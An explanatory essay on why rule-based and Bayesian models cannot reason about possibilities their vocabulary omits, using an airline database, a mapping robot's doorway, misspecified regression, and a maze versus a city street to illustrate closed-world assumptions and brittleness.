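# Unknown unknowns and brittle rule-based systems: why a model that omits a possibility cannot reason about it

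## Rules, models and the possibilities they leave out

A rule-based system is a program that applies explicit if-then rules to stated facts. Airline booking engines and tax software work this way, at least in part, as did the medical expert systems of the 1970s. Before such a program runs, its designers choose its vocabulary, which is the set of objects, properties and events that its facts and rules can mention. If something matters to the task but the vocabulary has no term for it, it cannot appear in any fact, rule or conclusion. Engineers call such a factor an unknown unknown. Statistical models and all other reasoners that work from a fixed list of possibilities have the same limit, but it is easiest to see in a small database.

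### A flight database that returns "no"

The usual example is an airline database that the computer scientist Raymond Reiter described in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). It lists every flight with the cities it connects. A simplified version has two flights, AC103 and AC203, and three cities, Toronto, Vancouver and Toulouse. It holds one fact, that AC203 flies from Toronto to Vancouver, and one rule, that every flight from Toronto to Vancouver serves a meal. From these, a program can derive that AC203 serves a meal, even though nobody entered that fact.

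Now a customer asks whether AC103 flies from Vancouver to Toulouse. The program searches the facts, tries the rule, finds nothing and returns "no".

The search shows only that the database has no such entry. If the airline enters every flight it runs, a missing entry means that the flight doesn't exist, and "no" is correct. If a clerk has typed in only half the timetable so far, the correct answer is "unknown". The entries are identical in both cases, and nothing in the database records whether the whole timetable was entered.

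The vocabulary has two predicates (terms for a property or a relation), one for a flight going from one city to another and one for a flight serving a meal. With two flights, three departure cities and three arrival cities, there are 18 possible statements about routes and two about meals. Each of the 20 is true or false, so the vocabulary can describe 2^20 = 1,048,576 different situations. The full list of situations that a model treats as possible is its state space. Many of these situations make no sense, such as AC103 flying from Toronto to Toronto, and a careful designer would add rules to exclude them. The one fact and one rule together cut the list to 196,608 situations, which still differ about the flight to Toulouse.

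The closed-world assumption treats whatever is neither stated nor derivable as false, which reduces the 196,608 situations to one. Reiter's formal version adds the negation of every simple statement that the database cannot prove, then answers queries from the enlarged database. The open-world assumption treats whatever is neither stated nor derivable as unknown, so all 196,608 situations remain possible.

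People adopt the closed-world assumption, despite how much it discards, mostly because it saves work. Reiter imagined four teachers, three students and a table of four facts about who teaches whom, and asked which teachers do not teach student B. Under the open-world assumption, the program returns no teachers, because the table contains no negative facts. Someone would first have to enter the eight teacher-student pairs that do not hold. Under the closed-world assumption, the program returns the two teachers one would expect. In a real timetable, the routes a flight does not fly vastly outnumber the ones it does, so nobody would enter them all.

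Reiter acknowledged that leaving negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", but he thought that most applications met this condition. Recording even a little uncertainty can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a clerk enters that AC103 leaves Vancouver for either Toulouse or Toronto, without knowing which. The program can prove neither destination, so it treats both as false, which contradicts the clerk's entry. Reiter proved that this contradiction cannot arise in a consistent database if each entry asserts at most one positive fact, because such a database cannot express "one or the other".

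### Negation as failure

In practice, programs compute the added negations when needed instead of storing them. They use negation as failure, which Clark (1978) stated as an inference rule in *Negation as Failure*: conclude not-P if every possible proof of P fails. Reiter pointed out that "not" in the programming language Prolog already meant "not provable".

The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains how this assumption changes the meaning of a set of rules. If the rules for a statement *a* have conditions *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, they are taken to cover every case in which *a* is true, so *a* is true if and only if at least one of the conditions is true. If *a* has no rules, it is false. The textbook's example is an electrical system in which a circuit breaker is assumed to be sound unless the user reports it broken. This is convenient because most breakers are sound, so users need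 to report only the exceptions.

The same pattern can occur in the airline's program. The program sells a seat if the flight serves the route and is not cancelled, but nobody connected the feed that reports cancellations. Because the program can never prove that a flight is cancelled, it treats every flight as not cancelled and keeps selling seats on cancelled flights.

A standard way to handle exceptions is to write a rule as "normally, if *c* then *b*", which in the textbook's notation becomes "*b* if *c* and nothing abnormal". This does not cover exceptions that nobody thought of. "Abnormal" is itself a statement under closure, so the system treats it as false unless a user reports it or a rule derives it. When an abnormality has not been described, the system therefore assumes the case is normal and concludes *b* from *c*.

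### Closing part of the world

Neither the open-world nor the closed-world assumption works well across a whole database. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, call both extreme. Under the open-world assumption, a database of positive facts can never return "no", while under the closed-world assumption it returns "no" in cases where it should abstain. The researchers consider the closed-world assumption reasonable for a company's employees, enrolled students and members of major sports leagues, where a formal procedure puts every member on the list.

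The local closed-world assumption is a compromise. As *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) defines it, a database is closed for certain predicates and open for all others. An airline, for example, might declare its list of routes complete and leave everything else open.

Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built the idea into a planner, a program that works out sequences of actions. The planner keeps one store of facts, each marked true or false, and a second store that records which parts of the first are complete. To answer a query, it looks for the fact in the first store and returns its truth value if the fact is there. If the fact is missing, the planner answers "false" if the completeness records cover the query and "unknown" otherwise.

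In their example, a software agent has to find an Alaska Airlines ticket from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. It contacts the airline and finds none. If it has a record that the airline gives complete information about its own flights, it can stop searching. Without that record, it has to try the travel agents too, and may contact the same one several times because several directories list it. Such records can also become outdated. In the planner's Unix setting, a complete record of the file lengths in a directory becomes incomplete once somebody moves in a file of unknown length.

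Local closure is a clear improvement, and designers should usually prefer it, but "complete" has a narrower meaning here than usual. Razniewski and colleagues call a database complete for a given query if it returns exactly the statements that an ideal database would return. In its simplest form, the ideal database contains every true statement that the given predicates can express. An airline can therefore truthfully certify that its database is complete, with every flight and route included, but the certificate covers nothing that the predicates leave out.

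Systems that make the open-world assumption have this problem too. *Physical Reasoning in an Open World* (Zeng and Davis, 2022) gives the example of an airline that loses a locked duffel bag of clothes, which turns up days later in the wrong city. Nobody knows how the bag got there, but if it is still locked, its owner can be sure that the clothes are inside. Zeng and Davis wrote a program that draws similar conclusions about containers in a toy world. The program does not assume that its input lists every event. If an object is in an open box at one time, the program does not infer that it is still there later, since someone may have taken it out.

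The toy world, however, has six kinds of action: carrying, loading, unloading, sealing, unsealing and dumping. One of the program's principles is that an object can leave a sealed container only if someone unseals it. A thief who slits the side of the bag and takes the clothes performs none of the six actions. If told that nobody unsealed the bag, the program would wrongly conclude that the clothes are still inside. It can represent uncertainty about which of the listed events took place, but not the possibility of other kinds of event. This limit is no criticism of a proof of concept, but a buyer could overestimate what a system labelled "open-world" can handle.

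### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Three kinds of ignorance are easy to confuse. We can distinguish them by adding another predicate, "late", to the airline's database, so that it can record whether each flight is running late.

Whether flight AC203 is late today is a known unknown. The model has a term for "late" but doesn't yet have the answer, which a call to the airport would supply. To keep the question open, the designers have to exempt "late" from the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not recorded as false. Otherwise the database would return "not late" because it had no entry for a delay.

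Next, suppose an analyst replaces true and false with probabilities and gives "AC203 lands in Toulouse" a probability of zero. While the model runs, the zero does much the same damage as omitting the diversion, because updating on evidence multiplies the starting probability, and zero times anything is zero. But the diversion is still on the list, so anyone who reads through the model can find the zero, object to it and change it to one in a million.

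Then the authorities shut the airspace over Toronto. The database has terms for flights, cities, meals and delays but none for airspace, so it doesn't have even a zero or a blank field for the closure. The closure is an unknown unknown, a factor that matters but that the model cannot represent. A factor is an unknown unknown relative to a particular model, and everyone in the airline's operations room may know about this one. When people say "nobody could have known" after a failure, they often mean only that the model had no term for what happened.

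| Question | Closed world | Open world | Closed for routes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AC203 fly from Toronto to Vancouver? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does AC103 fly from Vancouver to Toulouse? | no | unknown | no |
| Is AC203 late today? | no | unknown | unknown |
| Is the airspace over Toronto shut? | no way to ask | no way to ask | no way to ask |

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a press briefing on 12 February 2002. A journalist said that reports showed no direct link between Iraq's government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied by distinguishing known knowns and known unknowns from unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". Lieutenant General William Bunker had already sorted the technical problems of new weapons systems into known unknowns and unknown unknowns in 1968, and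 by 1969 the aerospace business had shortened the latter to "unk-unks". In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld writes that he first heard a variant of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both sat on a commission on ballistic missile threats.

His story about that commission illustrates a different problem, the closed-world assumption. He recalls that some intelligence briefers had no information about a possible activity and inferred that it had not happened and would not. Some countries' missiles later proved more advanced than analysts had thought. The briefers could describe a foreign missile programme, but their files were far from complete and they took missing information to mean "no". Declaring the subject open would have fixed that mistake, but it does not help with the airspace over Toronto.

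Usage of these terms varies in machine learning. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes the closed-set assumption, under which a classifier trained on cats and dogs implicitly treats the world as containing no other classes. He counts classes beyond the training set as known unknowns if the designers allow for them. In this report's terms, the bare question "is this something else?" is then a known unknown, but a fox remains an unknown unknown because the classifier has no way to describe one.

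### Brittleness

A brittle system performs well in the conditions it was designed for and fails abruptly outside them. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, a model learns a sine curve from inputs between −π and π, follows the curve closely in that range, and goes wrong beyond it. The model's estimated uncertainty grows outside the range, which gives a user some warning. The flight database can return correct answers for years, but on the day the airspace shuts, it lists AC203 exactly as it did the day before, with no warning.

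Statisticians call a related fault misspecification, meaning that a model's set of hypotheses does not include the true one. A forecaster who attributes every flight delay to either weather or crew shortages has a misspecified model on the day of an air traffic control strike.

A fixed list of possibilities can suit some tasks. In a maze, the walls and the permitted moves may be all there is, in which case a program can correctly treat its list as complete. Doing the same on a crowded street is dangerous even if the program's reasoning is flawless, because something can happen that isn't on the list.

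With "late" added, the two-flight database can describe 4,194,304 situations. Deduction rules out some of them, and probabilistic updating shifts weight among those that are left. This list has no situation in which Toronto's airspace is shut, and neither method can add one, however long it runs or however good the evidence is. To include that possibility, somebody has to add a term to the vocabulary. A single yes-or-no term for the airspace doubles the list to 8,388,608.

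## Why more evidence does not bring back an omitted possibility

More data corrects many faults in a model. If a forecaster's estimate of the share of late flights is too low, a year of records will raise it, because the right share is among the answers the forecaster's model can give. When the model omits the right answer, more evidence can make a false one look certain.

### A rule with no way to state its condition

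Suppose the airline adds the term "grounded" to its program, with two rules. A flight is grounded if it has no crew, and it is grounded if its aircraft has failed inspection. The staff know a third rule, that a flight is grounded if the airspace over its departure city is shut, but the program still has no term for airspace. A rule "fires" when the stated facts satisfy its condition. The airspace rule can never fire, because the program cannot hold any fact that would satisfy its condition.

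Now the airspace over Toronto closes. AC203 has a crew and a working aircraft, so neither of the program's rules fires. A query about whether the flight is grounded returns "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "no" under the closed-world assumption.

A clerk could enter the crew's names, the inspection certificate and ten years of past routes without changing the program's answer. Suppose two days are alike in everything the program's vocabulary can describe, but the airspace is open on Monday and shut on Tuesday. The program applies the same rules to the same facts on both days, so it must give the same answer. A faster or cleverer reasoning method would not help, because the program never receives the fact that distinguishes the two days.

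In practice the two days would not stay alike for long. A closed airspace has effects that the vocabulary does cover. Flights run late, and a clerk may enter directly that AC203 is grounded. That entry corrects the answer for AC203 but for no other flight out of Toronto, since no rule connects them. The late flights are some evidence, but the program can trace them only to causes it has terms for. Most omitted factors leave traces like these, so it is reasonable to hope that evidence will eventually expose them. Probability theory is the standard tool for reasoning from effects back to causes, so it is a good place to test that hope.

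### A prior of zero, and no prior at all

In Bayesian statistics, every hypothesis has a prior, which is its probability before the evidence, and a posterior, which is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ (the sum of P(H′) × P(E | H′) over every hypothesis H′ on the list)

Here P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence E if hypothesis H is true. The top line shows why a prior of zero, like the analyst's for AC203 landing in Toulouse, stays zero whatever the evidence.

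Suppose a stranger has two fair coins and one with heads on both sides, picks a coin and tosses three heads in a row. An observer who gave each coin a one-in-three chance of being picked now thinks there is an 80% chance that it is the two-headed coin. Another observer, who was certain from the start that the stranger would use a fair coin, still puts that chance at zero, and would do so even after three thousand heads.

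The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against priors of zero or one for anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley would leave a little probability, perhaps one in a million, even for the moon being made of green cheese, because someone who gave it zero probability would not change their mind even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

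The advice is sound, but a modeller can follow it only for hypotheses already on the list. An omitted hypothesis has no prior to raise, and the sum in Bayes' rule does not include it. Because the listed probabilities must add up to one, leaving a hypothesis out amounts to certainty that one of the others is true, even if none of them has a high probability.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, distinguish the working statistician from the "Bayesian agent", an idealised reasoner that learns only by applying Bayes' rule to a fixed list of hypotheses. The agent is certain that one of these hypotheses is exactly true, although the statistician who wrote the list usually doesn't believe this. They write that, for the agent, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

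A classical theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob says that, given rich enough data, the posterior settles on the truth with probability one, provided the truth is among the possibilities the prior covers. The "probability one" is the agent's own prior probability. As Gelman and Shalizi point out, an agent whose list omits the truth therefore still counts the theorem as applying to it, because it gives zero probability to the data on which it would fail to converge. The agent cannot tell from inside the model that the guarantee does not hold.

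*Learning and Discovery* (Grant and Quiggin, 2006) describes the same gap in decision theory. The two economists note that Bayesian learning steadily removes states from a list, but that economists had no matching theory of how the list grows. They imagine a physicist who fires an electron beam at a thin metal sheet, expecting the electrons either to pass through or to be absorbed. The physicist has not considered a third possible outcome, a burst of gamma rays. The physicist may come up with new hypotheses about what atoms contain if the burst occurs, but otherwise never learns that it was possible.

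Evidence can prompt a discovery, but the physicist still has to invent the new hypothesis, and Bayes' rule has no step for that. The instrument must also be able to record the unexpected result. A detector that reports only "passed" or "absorbed" would record the gamma rays as one or the other.

Their other example involves no new evidence. An economist explains countries' growth by initial income, physical capital and dominant religion. Looking again at the same data, the economist notices that Hong Kong grew far faster than the model predicts, and adds a measure of openness to trade, which the economist had not thought of before.

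### One hundred scans of a doorway

A robot mapping a building divides the floor into cells and considers two hypotheses for each cell. If the cell is "wall", 95% of its scans should come back blocked, with the other 5% allowing for sensor error. If the cell is "free", 5% should come back blocked. The robot starts with equal priors and treats the scans as independent.

One cell is a doorway, which is not on the robot's list. People are standing in it or walking through it 60% of the time, so about 60% of scans come back blocked.

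Each blocked scan multiplies the odds in favour of "wall" by 0.95/0.05, which is 19. Each clear scan divides them by 19. After 60 blocked scans and 40 clear ones, the divisions cancel 40 of the multiplications and leave 20, so the odds for "wall" are 19^20, or about 4 × 10^25 to 1.

The robot is now almost certain of something false, although its arithmetic is correct and its sensor works as designed. More scans would make it even more certain. With 600 blocked scans out of 1,000, the odds are 19^200, a number with 256 digits.

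Such certainty seems unreasonable because neither hypothesis fits the data. A real wall should have returned about 95 blocked scans and an empty cell about five, so a count of 60 is extremely improbable under both. The count is further from what an empty cell would produce, and Bayes' rule uses only the ratio between the two probabilities, so it favors the wall. A separate check of the data against the winning hypothesis could reveal the poor fit, but the rule doesn't include one.

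If the designers had included the hypothesis "doorway, 60% blocked" with a prior of only one in a million, it would typically have taken the lead after about 25 scans. After the same 100 scans, it would have been favoured over "wall" by about 3 × 10^18 to 1. Evidence can quickly overcome a tiny prior, but it cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that the model does not include.

### The closest hypothesis on the list

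The doorway illustrates a general result from Berk (1966), *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. If the true hypothesis isn't among those listed, the posterior ends up confined, as data accumulate, to the listed hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. This holds under certain regularity conditions, which are technical requirements on the model and the data.

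Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly a hypothesis's probabilities fit the outcomes that actually occur. For each possible outcome, take the logarithm of the true probability divided by the probability under the hypothesis. Then average these logarithms, weighting each outcome by its true probability:

D = the sum over outcomes x of q(x) × ln(q(x) ÷ p(x))

Here q is the true distribution and p is the one under the hypothesis. D is zero if the two agree exactly and positive otherwise. For the doorway, with its 60% of blocked scans:

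- "wall": 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05) ≈ 0.56 per scan
- "free": 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.95) ≈ 1.14 per scan

"Wall" is closer to the truth, so its probability approaches 1 as scans accumulate. The distances also determine how fast this happens. Gelman and Shalizi state that the posterior probability of a hypothesis after *n* observations is roughly its prior multiplied by e^(−*n* × gap), where the gap is its distance from the truth minus the smallest distance on the list. The gap for "free" is 0.589, so after 100 scans the odds of "wall" over "free" are e^58.9, or about 4 × 10^25, the same as before.

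The formula depends only on the gap. If both hypotheses were much farther from the truth but the gap were still 0.589, the robot would become nearly certain at the same rate. A posterior close to 100% therefore shows that one hypothesis is far ahead of the others on the list, but not that it fits the data well.

Changing how often people use the doorway changes the result:

| True share of scans blocked | Distance to "wall" | Distance to "free" | Where the posterior goes |
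|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (a real wall) | 0 | 2.65 | "wall", correctly |
| 60% | 0.56 | 1.14 | "wall" |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | back and forth |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.32 | "free" |

The last row is dangerous because, with 30 blocked scans in 100, the odds for "free" are 19^40 (about 10^51) to 1, and the robot will plan routes through a cell that someone occupies nearly a third of the time. Relative entropy measures how well a hypothesis fits the sensor readings but ignores the harm a mistake would do, so the hypothesis that fits best may well be the worst one to act on.

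If each scan is equally likely to come back blocked or clear, the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. The robot almost never stays undecided at 50–50, though that would be a fairly accurate summary of its position. The odds are 19 raised to the number of blocked scans minus the number of clear ones, and that difference varies like the difference between heads and tails in a long series of coin tosses. After 100 scans, the two counts are equal in only about 8% of runs. In the rest, the odds are at least 361 to 1 in favor of one hypothesis, and in more than a third of all runs they exceed a trillion to 1.

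The matter does not settle with time either. The score never stops returning to level and crossing over, although the stretches between crossings tend to get longer. Anyone who checks the posterior at a given moment will probably find near-certainty, and much later may find near-certainty of the opposite. Berk had already shown by example that the posterior need not converge when several hypotheses remain in the closest set.

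Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider almost the same case, with listed rates of 20% and 80% and a true rate of 50%. For any number of observations *n*, the odds have at least a 0.32 chance of favoring one hypothesis over the other by more than 2^(√*n*/2) to 1. At 10,000 observations, that is about 10^15 to 1, even though the two hypotheses are equally wrong. They also consider a true rate of 60%, which makes the 80% hypothesis the closer one. After 50 observations, the 80% hypothesis still fails to lead in about one run in ten. If 80% were the true rate, this would happen in fewer than one run in 10,000. Leaving out the truth therefore makes learning slower and less reliable, even when the evidence eventually favors the better approximation.

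### When the closest hypothesis does not win

Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, later gave conditions under which the posterior converges on a single hypothesis even though the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that in much larger models the posterior concentrates near the points in the model closest to the truth, at a rate that depends on the size of the model and on how much prior probability lies near those points. Many statisticians drew a simpler lesson, that a Bayesian with a wrong model at least ends up with the best approximation the model contains.

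In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) tested that lesson on linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics. A linear regression models an outcome as a weighted sum of other measurements, called predictors, plus random noise. The standard version assumes the noise has the same spread everywhere. The researchers generated artificial data that violated this assumption.

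For each data point they simulated a fair coin toss. On tails, they drew the predictors at random and set the outcome to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with a variance of 1/20. On heads, they set every predictor and the outcome to exactly zero. The Bayesian method could use up to 50 predictors, of which only the first four mattered, and it estimated how many to include and the weight of each. As a control, they ran the same method on data whose noise had a variance of 1/40 at every point, which made the assumption true and kept the overall amount of noise the same. They averaged the results over 30 runs.

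The setup favored the method by including the correct formula, with four predictors at a weight of 0.1 each, on the list. But the model had no way to describe noise that varies from point to point. The points at zero look harmless because they lie exactly on the line that the method is supposed to find.

Standard Bayesian regression did very well on the control data. On the other data it did badly, adding many predictors that were unrelated to the outcome. Up to about 100 data points, its average squared prediction error was roughly three times that of the best formula on the list. It was also overconfident, predicting smaller errors than it went on to make. By about the 90th point in one run, an event had occurred to which the model and its prior together gave a probability below e^−30, less than one in ten trillion.

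The method recovered with enough data, but recovery took much longer when the researchers allowed 100 predictors instead of 50. On the control data, the longer list made no difference. Making a model bigger therefore does not necessarily guard against omissions. Here, the extra 50 predictors made the results worse and did not supply the one thing the model lacked.

A blend of wrong hypotheses can predict the data better than any one of them. In the doorway example, "wall" and "free" are both wrong, but a blend of 61% "wall" and 39% "free" predicts exactly the right share of blocked scans, 60%. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" when some blend of the listed hypotheses is closer to the truth than any one of them, and "benign" when no blend is. In their regression, the posterior spread over many poor formulas whose blend gave very sharp predictions for the points at zero. Bayes'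 rule scores the blend by the probability it gives to the data, so the poor formulas kept their weight. They predicted the outcome badly at all the other points, which raised the squared error the researchers measured but did not reduce the formulas' weight under Bayes' rule.

Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose the data to cause trouble, calling the design "evilly chosen". They also acknowledge that their finite number of simulations does not prove the method would fail forever with an unlimited supply of predictors, though Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved permanent failure in a related and more artificial problem. When Grünwald and van Ommen added a little noise to the easy points, the effect shrank but did not disappear. They also cite later work by Rianne de Heide on several real data sets, where a modified method substantially outperformed the standard one.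 The failure seems to be real and can occur in ordinary work, but how often it does is much less clear.

The modified method, SafeBayes, makes the posterior respond less strongly to data. It raises the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis to a power between zero and one, called the learning rate. A rate of one gives ordinary Bayesian updating, while a rate of zero leaves the posterior equal to the prior. SafeBayes picks the rate by testing how well individual hypotheses drawn from the posterior, rather than their blend, predict each new data point. In the simulations, it was nearly as good as the standard method when the model was right and far better when the model was wrong. Choosing the learning rate by standard Bayesian methods did not work, because those methods favour the same misleading blend.

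SafeBayes can restore the best hypothesis on the list, but it does not add new ones. In one version of the regression experiment, it chose a learning rate of about 0.4. At that rate, the robot's odds for "wall" would be 19^8, or about 17 billion to 1, which is far less than 4 × 10^25 but still badly wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen say in the *Supplementary material* to their paper that misspecification causes some problems that SafeBayes cannot handle.

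### "All models are wrong"

Statisticians have a well-known reply that omissions don't necessarily make a model useless, since every model leaves things out and many still work. They usually quote George Box's line "All models are wrong, but some are useful". According to *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), an article from the statistical software company SAS, Box used the full sentence as a section heading in a 1978 conference paper, and it reached a wider public in a 1987 textbook he wrote with Norman Draper. He had made the same argument in 1976, when he wrote that nature contains no exact straight lines or bell curves, but a statistician who assumes both can often derive results that match the real world closely enough.

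Gelman and Shalizi say that every model used in social science is false, and that an analyst with enough data could reject any of them. They still fit models, because reasoning from a model requires only that it resemble the world "in the respects which matter to us".

The robot would fit this description if its programmers replaced the two hypotheses with every possible rate of blocked scans from 0 to 100%. Grünwald and van Ommen note that adding the rates between their two listed ones fixes their own coin-like example in the same way. The robot would then learn a rate of about 60% and forecast next month's share of blocked scans quite accurately. Its model would still include no people or doors, and it would still treat each scan as independent of the last, which is false whenever somebody stops in the doorway to talk.

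This false model is good enough for estimating the average delay on a route past that cell. It cannot help with choosing a quiet hour to cross, because it has no term for the time of day. It also cannot help with deciding whether to slow down near the cell, because that depends on whether whatever is in the way could get hurt.

The reply therefore holds when the omitted factor does not affect the decision at hand, meaning that the best action would be the same whatever the factor turned out to be. An omission is also nearly harmless if choosing the wrong action has only minor consequences. The robot's original mistake of marking the doorway as a wall is nearly harmless if it only makes a delivery take ten seconds longer. But if the building's managers use the same map to plan an evacuation, their plan will leave out an exit.

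Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of American voters by Gelman and his colleagues that shows the same dependence. The first model let some states lean more Republican than others but wrongly assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. When the researchers let the effect vary, they found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The first model might have been good enough for someone who only wanted to know whether richer voters tended, on the whole, to vote Republican. It would have misled a campaign deciding where to tailor its message by income.

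In his 1976 paper, Box asks scientists to be "alert to what is importantly wrong", although his slogan is sometimes quoted as a general excuse. Importance depends on the use, so someone has to judge it again whenever a model is put to a new purpose. A posterior probability doesn't help with that judgment, because the robot's was just as high for the delivery route as for the evacuation plan. The closure of Toronto's airspace doesn't matter to a clerk using the flight database to print next summer's timetable, but a passenger who uses the same entry to decide whether to leave for the airport will have a wasted journey.

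## Judging whether a task is closed: a maze and a city street

Whether an omission matters depends on how people use the model, so someone has to look for dangerous omissions before putting a rule-based system to work. A task is closed for a given system if the system's vocabulary can describe everything that could change which action is best, and if the facts the system relies on stay true while it acts. The system can then safely treat its list of possibilities as complete. A designer can't establish that a task is closed by examining the model alone, because the model has no term for what it leaves out, but can look for signs that the task isn't closed.

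### Six questions for each rule

The airline's program sells a seat if the flight serves the route and is not cancelled. Before trusting that rule, its designer can ask:

1. What has to be true for the rule to work? Someone has to enter cancellations, the database has to hold the right number of seats, and the airport has to be open.
2. Does the vocabulary cover everything that can affect the outcome? The program has terms for flights and cancellations but none for whether the airport is open.
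3. Who or what can change the environment while the program runs? Weather, mechanics and air traffic controllers can all stop a flight after the program has sold the seat.
4. Do other agents act in it? An agent is anyone or anything that chooses its own actions. A reseller might reserve every seat on a flight and release them an hour before departure, which no storm would do.
5. Does absence from the record mean absence? A missing cancellation means "not cancelled" only if somebody has the job of entering every cancellation, and does it promptly.
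6. What does one error cost? Here it is usually a refund and an angry passenger.

How much doubt a designer can accept about the other answers depends on how much harm an error can do. Suppose a program makes a million decisions a year, and an unlisted circumstance spoils one in 100,000, or about ten a year. If each mistake leads to a $300 refund, the total is about $3,000 a year, which is probably less than it would cost to prevent them. If each mistake could kill someone, the same error rate would make the program unusable.

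A task can also be closed in some respects and open in others. Zeng and Davis make this point about physical reasoning, where a problem may list every object but not every outside event, or give the starting position exactly and the laws of motion only roughly.

The weak point of the procedure is the list of conditions, because designers can write down only those they think of. They can usually find several more by asking people who do the job by hand and by checking records of past failures. Many of the missing conditions are common knowledge, so finding them takes relatively little effort.

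### A maze with 2^180 layouts

A square maze of 10 rows and 10 columns has 180 places where an internal wall may or may not stand, because each row and each column has nine boundaries between neighbouring cells. That allows 2^180 layouts, or about 1.5 × 10^54, which is too many for anyone to write a separate instruction for each.

A method called breadth-first search handles all of them with the same few steps:

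1. Put the starting cell in a queue and mark it as seen.
2. Take the cell at the front of the queue. For each neighbour that is unseen and has no wall in between, mark it as seen, note which cell led to it, and add it to the back of the queue.
3. Repeat until the exit turns up or the queue is empty.

The program adds cells to the queue in order of their distance from the start, so the first route it finds to the exit is a shortest one. Each of the 100 cells enters the queue at most once, and the program checks each possible internal wall at most twice, once from either side. It therefore makes at most 360 such checks, whatever the layout.

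If the queue empties before the search finds the exit, the program reports that no route exists. The same inference from "not found" to "false" failed for the flight database, but it is valid in the maze because "cell", "wall" and "move" describe everything that affects whether there is a route, and the search has visited every cell reachable from the start. The number of situations doesn't determine whether a task is open, since the maze is closed despite having about 10^48 times as many situations as the original two-flight database, which was open.

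Even in a maze, a rule can depend on a condition that it doesn't mention. A robot with no map can follow walls by keeping its right hand on the wall. If every internal wall connects to the outer wall, the robot will eventually pass along every corridor. But suppose the only internal walls are three sides of a single cell near the middle, and the goal is inside that cell. The robot starts in a corner with its hand on the outer wall, goes round the 36 cells at the edge, and arrives back where it began. It will repeat this loop forever and never reach the goal. Breadth-first search, given a map of the same maze, finds the goal.

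The vocabulary is adequate here because it has a term for walls. A designer can use it to state the missing condition, that all walls connect to the boundary, and write a program to check it. The question of what has to be true for the rule to work is meant to reveal such conditions.

Now suppose the maze has a gate between two cells, and a keeper opens and shuts it. Whether the gate is open or shut, the maze still has one of the 2^180 layouts, so the program can describe it. But it cannot describe the change from one layout to the other. It might search at nine o'clock with the gate shut and correctly report that there is no route. When the keeper opens the gate at five past nine, the report becomes false, although no fact in the program has changed.

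If the gate opens and shuts on alternate moves, the designer can easily repair the model by replacing the 100 cells with 200 combinations of cell and gate position and allowing the robot to wait. Breadth-first search then works again. If the keeper moves the gate for reasons of their own, the designer would have to model what the keeper can do and perhaps what the keeper wants, so it is simpler to lock the gate. Designers often close a task this way, by changing the environment to fit the model, which is one reason factories put robots behind fences.

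### A city street

A simple driving rule might be to continue if the light is green and there is no vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian in the lane ahead. If the car's model describes a junction with 40 yes-or-no facts, it can represent about 1.1 trillion situations. That is a tiny fraction of the number for the maze, but the answers to the six questions are much worse.

| Question | Maze with fixed walls | Maze with a keeper's gate | City street |
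|---|---|---|---|
| What has to be true? | The map is right | The map is right and the gate stays put | The sensors pick out whatever is in the lane, other people mostly obey the signals, the brakes grip the road, and much else |
| Does the vocabulary cover what matters? | Yes | All but the keeper | No, and new things keep arriving |
| Who can change the environment? | Nobody | The keeper | Everyone there, road crews, the weather and the car itself |
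| Do other agents act in it? | No | One | Many |
| Does absence from the record mean absence? | Yes | Only when someone made the map | No, since a parked van can hide a child |
| What does one error cost? | A few wasted moves | A wasted trip | Possibly a life |

Engineers try to limit what a driving system must handle on the street by specifying its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is supposed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) argues that nobody can define this domain completely enough to describe every situation the car will have to cope with, and that even a well-defined domain contains too many combinations to test.

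The complaint about testing also applies to the maze, since nobody could test all 2^180 layouts. But testing them all is unnecessary, because a short proof shows that breadth-first search works on every one. Such a proof cannot resolve the complaint about definition, because it covers only the situations that its terms can describe.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) shows that a written description of a driving domain only coarsely approximates the relevant part of the world. An engineer can list the traffic lights, signs, lanes, road layout and road users at one intersection. But software that works from camera images also depends on the lighting, the weather, and the colour and texture of everything in view, and no one can specify all of that.

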